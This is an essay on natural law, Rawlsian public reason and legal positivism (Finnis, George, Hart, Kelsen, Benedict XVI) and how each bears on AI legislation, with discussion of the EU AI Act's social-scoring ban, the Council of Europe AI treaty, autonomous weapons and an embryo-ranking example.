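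Gabriel thinks fair principles are hard to find. He cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in the discussion. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. In a 2025 article with Geoff Keeling, *A Matter of Principle?*, he puts more weight on fair processes and argues that the operation of AI systems needs a justification that the people it affects could accept.

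Natural lawyers can fairly ask what makes a process or a consensus good enough. Gabriel says that AI may need constraints against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports those practices, so he cannot treat local agreement as the final authority. *Justice After Identity* (2026), which draws on his work, similarly treats human preferences as evidence about how AI should behave and not as the final standard. Once someone accepts a standard above agreement, natural lawyers will say that this is what natural law has always meant. Gabriel would look for wider agreement, like the agreement on human rights. That is practical, but it does not explain why the wider group is right.

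Finnis and Robert George, an American legal philosopher, reply more boldly that natural-law arguments already are public reasons. These arguments don't rely on scripture or a church, and anyone may examine their premises and object to them. George argues that Rawls has no good ground for excluding a sound argument that is open to everyone merely because many reasonable people have not accepted it.

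Rawls had considered arguments of this kind, including some that condemn homosexual relations on philosophical grounds. He grants that they may be rational and secular, but he treats them the same way as religious arguments because they depend on a moral doctrine about how people should live. Defining "public" doesn't settle the dispute for either side. If the word means "open to examination by reason", Finnis and George are right that natural law arguments are public, but utilitarian arguments are public too, and a legislator has several public reasons that conflict. If it means "acceptable to people who keep their own reasonable doctrines", only some natural law arguments qualify. The previous section's argument for letting families challenge a housing decision would qualify, since one can restate it in terms of fair treatment by the state, but an argument about the purpose of sex or the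 soul's relation to the body would not.

Critics also complain that public reason is not neutral, and they are right in one sense. Rawls counts a doctrine as reasonable only if it supports a constitutional democracy with equal basic liberties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains, supporters of this approach think liberal institutions pass the test and illiberal ones fail it. The view that the state should promote one true religion is therefore ruled out in advance. Rawls is open about this and describes political values as moral values. He argues that citizens need some shared terms and that his require less agreement than a full theory of the human good.

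This defence works better when people disagree about how to treat citizens than when they disagree about who counts as one. The philosopher Michael Sandel raised the example of Abraham Lincoln's 1858 debates with Stephen Douglas over slavery. Rawls replied that public reason clearly supports Lincoln, because equal basic liberties rule slavery out. But they rule it out only if society owes liberty to enslaved people, which many defenders of slavery denied. *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises a related problem about AI systems that might develop the two capacities Rawls attributes to citizens, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Applying his political conception to such systems would require answering a question about personhood that he tried to avoid.

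### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The Universal Declaration, which Leo praised in his address, is a useful test because its drafters had to decide whether to mention natural law. The draft of Article 1 that reached a committee of the UN General Assembly in 1948 described human beings as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Brazil wanted the article to say that God had created human beings in his image. Other delegates objected to both phrases. The Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, argued that if the article mentioned neither God nor nature, believers could still find God in it and others could accept it. The committee removed "by nature", and Brazil withdrew its proposal.

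Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher and follower of Aquinas, took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights in the same period. He recalled that someone was surprised that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The answer was that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why. Maritain believed that natural law was the correct answer to that question. But he thought people could agree on practical principles without agreeing on natural law, and he did not make acceptance of his philosophy a condition of cooperation.

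This history counts against Leo's proposal that natural law should unite legislators, because in 1948 delegates found it easier to unite once they had removed the reference to nature. It does not show that natural law is false, or even that the Declaration can do without it. The Commission notes that the Declaration recognises an "inherent dignity", and infers that the delegates were declaring rights that existed before any legislator acted. That is a reasonable reading, but the delegates deliberately left room for others. Removing the reference did not produce complete agreement either. Eight states abstained, among them Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union, and some countries have since criticised the Declaration as too Western.

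Legislators can sometimes agree on a result without agreeing even on a list of rights. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" when people accept a particular result without settling the principle behind it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) recommends his approach for AI because judges can compare concrete cases without first deciding what justice is. However, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that one existing attempt to align AI using cases lets experts decide how the cases should vary, which narrows the range of views it can reflect. Incompletely theorized agreements may also break down when a new case forces people to explain their reasons.

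### An illustration: AI that selects embryos

Suppose a fertility clinic creates eight embryos for a couple and uses an AI system to rank them by their chance of leading to a healthy birth. The clinic transfers the highest-ranked embryo and discards the lowest. Suppose also that a parliament is considering a bill with two parts. The first requires the clinic to disclose how often the predictions are wrong, let the couple question a ranking, and name a doctor who is responsible for it. The second forbids the clinic from discarding an embryo because of its rank. The encyclical does not discuss this use of AI.

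The first part should attract wide support. It gives the couple the kind of recourse that Leo XIV wants wherever algorithms affect people's opportunities. Most secular patients would want the same, and they don't have to agree about human nature to want to know whether a prediction is any good.

The second part divides them. In paragraph 55, Leo writes that the first human right is the right to life "from conception to its natural end". If that is true, the clinic is discarding human beings with full rights, and a more accurate ranking does not excuse it. The Commission gives a ban on abortion as an example of a natural law conclusion that follows from the prohibition of homicide. A ban on discarding embryos would presumably be another, and no parliament would be entitled to decide otherwise.

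Opponents also believe that it is wrong to kill innocent people. They deny that an embryo a few days old is a person, either because it has never been conscious or because they think moral status develops during pregnancy. George replies that an embryo is already a living human organism directing its own growth, and that if worth depended on abilities, adults would not have equal worth either. This argument is serious and uses no religious premise, but embryology cannot establish that every human organism has full moral worth, which is the premise opponents reject. Aquinas, relying on Aristotle's biology, thought that the rational soul arrived some time after conception, although he also condemned abortion before that point. His modern followers say that better science would have changed his mind. Perhaps it would, but then the conclusion depends on a disputed interpretation of the science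 as well as a precept that everyone acknowledges.

Rawls's discussion of abortion suggests what he would say here. He holds that citizens should vote for the balance of political values they sincerely think most reasonable, and that the result is legitimate law even if it is mistaken. Catholics may keep arguing against a right to abortion, as he says Cardinal Joseph Bernardin did in public reason, and they need not exercise the right themselves. But that last point would not satisfy someone who believes abortion clinics kill people, just as an abolitionist would not have been satisfied to hear that he need not own slaves. Rawls is more convincing when he says that a legislature has to decide somehow and that losing a vote does not entitle anyone to resist by force.

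A sensible parliament would probably vote on the two parts separately, so that patients could challenge a bad prediction without waiting for a theory of personhood. Natural law would give a Catholic legislator a reason to support both. Her opponents would still regard the second part as one side's view, and embryo selection is just the kind of "personal life" issue for which Leo particularly recommended natural law as a compass.

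## Legal positivism and the foundations that AI law already has

Suppose the parliament in the embryo example votes down the ban. A Catholic legislator may believe that the law permits killing, while the clinic's lawyer advises that discarding embryos is lawful. Legal positivists think both could be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, positivists hold that the existence and content of law depend on social facts and not on the law's merits. They can still think the merits matter a great deal.

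### What Hart's positivism leaves open

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) defended this thesis as the English reformers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin had understood it. They held that, unless a constitution or another legal provision says otherwise, a rule does not stop being law because it is immoral, and does not become law because it would be a good one. A statute that let a ministry rank citizens by political loyalty could therefore be valid law. A right to challenge the ranking would not be law until someone with legal authority made it so, even if justice plainly required it.

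Bentham thought that confusing law with morality led to two opposite mistakes. An anarchist reasons that a rule that ought not to be law is not law, so he may ignore it, while a reactionary assumes that a rule is as it ought to be because it is law. Neither Bentham nor Austin denied that moral opinion shapes law, or that a statute may refer to moral principles. Bentham accepted that a constitution could place legal limits on the supreme legislature, whereas Austin thought such limits were only political or moral.

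Hart also insisted that positivism does not depend on any doubt about moral truth. Austin, for example, was a positivist who believed that the ultimate principles of morality were God's commands. Hart argued that even proof that a law was wicked would show only that it ought not to be law. A legislator can therefore accept everything Hart says about validity and still use natural law to decide how to vote. In *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, Green (2008) criticises Hart for denying that law and morality have any necessary connection. One such connection, Green argues, is that law is by its nature morally fallible. That gives legislators more reason to look for guidance outside the law.

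Hart even found a small place for natural law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that a human legal system would have no point without rules against violence and rules about property. He called this the "minimum content of natural law" and based it on five facts: people are vulnerable, roughly equal in strength, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and strength of will. He imagined people who would not need such rules because they had shells like giant land crabs, could not injure one another, and took their food from the air.

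This argument starts from human nature, as Aquinas's does, but it assumes only that people want to survive. Hart thought people's other purposes conflict too much to support a longer list, though Finnis would disagree. Hart's minimum is also so low that a society that protected slave owners and left slaves with nothing would meet it.

AI could weaken one of Hart's five facts, rough equality, by which he meant that nobody is strong enough to dominate others for long without help. A government whose AI systems did most of its policing and fighting would need far fewer willing helpers. On Hart's account, it would have less reason to offer protection in return for obedience, and the people it ruled would depend more on its moral restraint. Hart did not discuss this, but he said his conclusions rested on facts that might one day change.

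### Kelsen's stronger claim

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen also separated law from justice, but he was much more sceptical than Hart about justice. In *General Theory of Law and State*, first published in 1945, Kelsen (1961) argues that people can often use reason to work out how to reach a goal, but never to decide which ultimate goals to have. A Christian may put the good of the soul above earthly goods, and a socialist may put security above freedom. Kelsen thought that emotion settles such rankings and that they are valid only for the person who makes them. He argued that people want to justify their wishes rationally, so they present those wishes as requirements of nature, reason or God. He called this self-deception, or ideology, and took natural law to be a typical case.

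Showing that most people share a value would not prove it just, since most people once believed that the sun went round the earth. Leo XIV could use the same comparison against anyone who bases human rights on consensus. He and Kelsen agree that consensus cannot prove what is just, but Leo thinks that reason can, and so rejects Kelsen's view that no proof is possible.

Kelsen drew his evidence from earlier natural law theories. Some offered formulas such as "to each his own", which can justify any legal order because they leave the law to decide what belongs to whom. Others had definite content but, he said, merely generalised from existing law, above all from laws protecting private property. The first criticism is a fair warning for AI policy, where "human dignity" can become such a formula if nobody says what it forbids. The second is too sweeping, because Aquinas held that human reason,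 not nature, introduced the division of possessions, and Leo XIV, in paragraph 67 of his encyclical, counts patents, algorithms and data among the goods meant for everyone, a view that does not copy existing property law.

Kelsen (1949), in *The Natural-Law Doctrine Before the Tribunal of Science*, adds that a consistent natural law theory has to be religious. He argues that a norm expresses somebody's will, so nature could contain norms only if God had put them there. *A Reappraisal of Kelsen's Rejection of the Natural Law Doctrine* replies that such objections may hold for some versions of natural law but not for all of them. Finnis's version is a likely exception, because he does not derive norms from nature. Kelsen could still say that what Finnis calls an insight into basic goods is only a strong preference, and neither man has an argument that the other would have to accept.

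Kelsen did not object to the demand that law be just, but he thought legal science could not determine what justice is. On his view, a legislator may vote for an AI law out of Catholic conviction, but she deceives herself if she believes that she discovered it through reason and that colleagues who reject it are mistaken. Natural law, Leo's compass, would only point her toward what she already wanted. Kelsen's theory of values therefore rules out guidance by natural law in Leo's sense, but other positivists need not share that theory.

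### Whether Leo makes a claim about validity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* describes the traditional dispute as one about legal validity. Natural law theorists hold that a rule's moral content affects whether it is law, as in the saying the entry attributes to Augustine that an unjust law is not law. Leo's address to the parliamentarians does not clearly go that far. It describes natural law as a compass for taking bearings "in legislating", which concerns what legislators should enact, and Hart could have no objection to that.

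The Cicero passage sounds stronger because he denies that the senate or the people can release anyone from natural law. Austin had examined a similar claim by the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, that human laws contrary to God's law have no validity. Austin thought Blackstone might mean that human laws ought to conform to divine law, or that God will punish lawmakers who ignore it, and he agreed with both. He rejected only a third reading, that a conflicting human law is not law at all. Cicero's words, as Leo used them, fit the first reading well enough. A parliament cannot repeal a moral duty, because it did not create that duty, but it can pass a valid statute that violates it.

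Leo's encyclical supports the same view. In paragraph 51, he writes that no human power can "legitimately" deny the rights people have because they are human, but he does not say that a statute denying them would have no legal force.

Thomas More, whom Leo held up to the politicians as an example, went further. According to his son-in-law William Roper, More told the court that condemned him that the Act of Parliament behind the charge was contrary to God's law and so could not bind a Christian. The court had him beheaded. Austin wrote that a court would answer such a plea by hanging the person who made it. He meant to show that wicked laws are still laws, and More's death shows that courts treat them as laws, but not that More was wrong to disobey. Austin himself thought people have a duty to resist a law that is wicked enough.

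Aquinas's position lies between More's plea and Austin's answer. He calls an unjust human law a perversion of law and says it does not bind in conscience, except perhaps where disobedience would cause scandal or disorder. Finnis takes this to mean that such a law can be legally valid but defective as law, much as bad medicine is still medicine. If Finnis is right, natural lawyers have little left to dispute with Hart about validity, and a natural lawyer can tell a company that an unjust AI statute is in force while advising its engineers not to carry it out.

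### Benedict XVI's case against positivism

Leo's address does not argue against positivism, but an earlier pope, Benedict XVI, did in *The Listening Heart* (2011), his speech to the German Bundestag. He said that a majority vote is a good enough test for most legislation but not where human dignity is at stake. He reminded his audience that under the Nazis the state had become an instrument for destroying right, and that members of the resistance had seen the law in force as unlawful. He also said that Christianity had pointed the state to nature and reason, and had never proposed a revealed legal code.

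Benedict thought that people had lost confidence in both nature and reason. If nature is only a set of causes and effects, as Kelsen described it, nobody can learn from it what to do. If reason covers only what people can verify or falsify, ethics becomes a private matter. He compared a culture that recognised only this kind of reason to a concrete bunker with no windows. He credited environmentalists with realising that the earth is not just raw material, and argued that human beings likewise have a nature they must respect.

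This is an argument against a theory of knowledge, and it applies to Kelsen much better than to Hart. A judge can hold that a law's validity depends on its enactment and also believe, like Benedict, that reason discovers moral truths. Benedict was more cautious than Leo about how easily people discover them. He told the legislators that on questions about the human person, what is right is "in no way simply self-evident today."

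Soon after the war, the legal theorist Gustav Radbruch had made the more direct charge that the slogan "law is law" left German lawyers unable to resist Nazi statutes. He had been a positivist himself, but he came to believe that a statute contrary to basic morality was not valid law. Hart found this naive, since positivism had accompanied liberal reform in England. He thought Radbruch wrongly assumed that calling a rule valid settles whether to obey it.

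Hart discussed the case of a woman who reported her husband's insulting remarks about Hitler in 1944 because she wanted to be rid of him. A court sentenced him to death, though the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 she pleaded that the sentence had been lawful, but a West German court convicted her, ruling that the Nazi statute offended the conscience of all decent people. Hart would have preferred either to let her go or to punish her under an openly retrospective law, which would have made it plain that punishing her meant sacrificing the important principle against retrospective punishment. He thought it clearer to say that some laws are "too evil to be obeyed" than to say that they are not laws, because many people will not believe the second claim and it starts a philosophical argument.

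Hart's reply is persuasive for critics and campaigners, who can condemn a government's AI surveillance without first showing that the statute authorizing it is void. It helps a judge less, because she has to apply the statute or resign unless some higher law allows her to set it aside. Germany's 1949 constitution gave its judges such a law by declaring human dignity inviolable and putting that principle beyond amendment. Benedict counted the constitution as part of the natural law inheritance. A positivist can also welcome its dignity clause, as a moral principle that people deliberately enacted.

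### What existing AI law rests on

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, rests on enacted law of this kind. Its main legal basis is the Union's power to harmonise the rules of its single market. Article 1 combines that commercial aim with the protection of health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. The Charter's first article declares human dignity inviolable. Its drafters avoided saying where dignity comes from, much as the Universal Declaration's drafters had. The English preamble mentions a "spiritual and moral heritage", while the German version also calls that heritage religious.

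The Act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to what Leo wants. It forbids AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in an unrelated context. Legislators wrote in the preamble that such systems may violate dignity and the values of equality and justice. A city that used such a score to move a family down its housing list because of unpaid library fines would probably break the rule. If the score were based on missed rent payments, officials would have to decide whether the penalty was disproportionate.

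The Act does not settle that second case. Hart thought that when a rule's wording does not decide a case, judges have to choose based on social aims, which need not be moral. But a judge applying this rule can hardly avoid a moral judgment, because the legislators wrote one into it. The natural law view that a family needs shelter to live might help her, as might a utilitarian account of the harm or an earlier ruling on proportionality. She can reach a decision without choosing among them.

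The housing system would probably also count as "high-risk" under the Act, which brings duties such as human oversight. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until as late as December 2027 for systems like this one and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did so because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and because it wanted to reduce companies' costs. These reasons are practical, and a better account of human dignity or human nature would not have removed them. But a delay still leaves families waiting longer for protection, and a natural lawyer can say that the city owes them a fair hearing even before the rules apply.

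The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to respect dignity and individual autonomy, and to provide remedies for violations. The treaty takes the content of human rights from obligations the parties already have under international and domestic law. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and binds only those that ratify it. A government that only signs has made a moral commitment but has not accepted the treaty's legal duties, which is the distinction Hart wanted people to keep clear.

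Neither the Act nor the treaty covers military defence, so Leo's firmest rule, that no artificial system may make a lethal decision, has to rest on other law. David Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, thinks much of that law exists. In June 2026, he argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established international law, and that its limits on war are well grounded in the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the laws of war. He also reads the encyclical as an update of corporate social responsibility, in line with principles on business and human rights that a UN body endorsed in 2011.

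If Scheffer is right, a government can adopt much of Leo's programme by citing agreements that states have already made, without taking a position on natural law. But the match is incomplete. Scheffer praises Ukraine's use of AI in autonomous weapons against Russia's invasion and thinks few people would deny such weapons to a nation fighting for its survival. The laws of war chiefly restrict whom an army may attack and how much harm it may do to civilians, whereas Leo's rule is about who makes the decision. A state that wants his rule will have to negotiate it and give reasons for it.

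### Whether rights need a recognised foundation

In paragraph 56 of the encyclical, Leo answers those content with existing law by warning that people in power may one day deny rights whose foundation is no longer recognised. Scheffer's own account partly supports this warning, since he describes support for human rights as weakening even though the treaties remain in place. Companies also write moral codes for their models, and these are easier to change than laws. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

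A positivist cannot answer Leo by pointing to the legal hierarchy alone. An official may fine a company because the AI Act allows it, and the Act is valid because the EU treaties authorise it. The treaties depend on states acting under their constitutions. Kelsen ended this chain with a "basic norm", the assumption that people ought to follow the first constitution. He did not claim that this made the constitution just. *The Drive towards Substance in Kelsen's Pure Theory of Law* (2026) points out that he accepted that a constitutional court might have the task of protecting slave owners' property. Independent courts protect the rights in the constitution, so people must choose the right ones to include and want to keep them.

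Leo's warning is similar to one that Jacques Maritain and other Christian thinkers gave after 1945. As Gibbs (2024) describes in *The Foundations of Constitutional Democracy*, they argued that the new democracies would relapse into totalitarianism without a moral foundation of the kind they proposed. Kelsen replied that democracy suits people who regard no opinion as absolutely true, because they have reason to give everyone an equal say. Gibbs disagrees with Kelsen and asks how he can call different opinions equally valid if no objective standard exists by which to compare them. This is a difficulty for Kelsen, but not for a democrat who believes that people are equal and has no theory of why.

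The predicted relapse has not happened in most of the countries these thinkers had in mind. Gibbs himself calls the basic structure of the post-war order remarkably constant, although he thinks the ideas behind it have shifted. A natural law theorist may reply that inherited beliefs have kept these countries stable, but he would then have to say how long that effect should last. Otherwise, no amount of stability could count against his view.

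Officially recognizing a higher law has not been enough to protect rights either. In 1958, Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain made obedience to God's law, as the Catholic Church taught it, a founding principle of the state, but the regime continued to censor newspapers and imprison its opponents.
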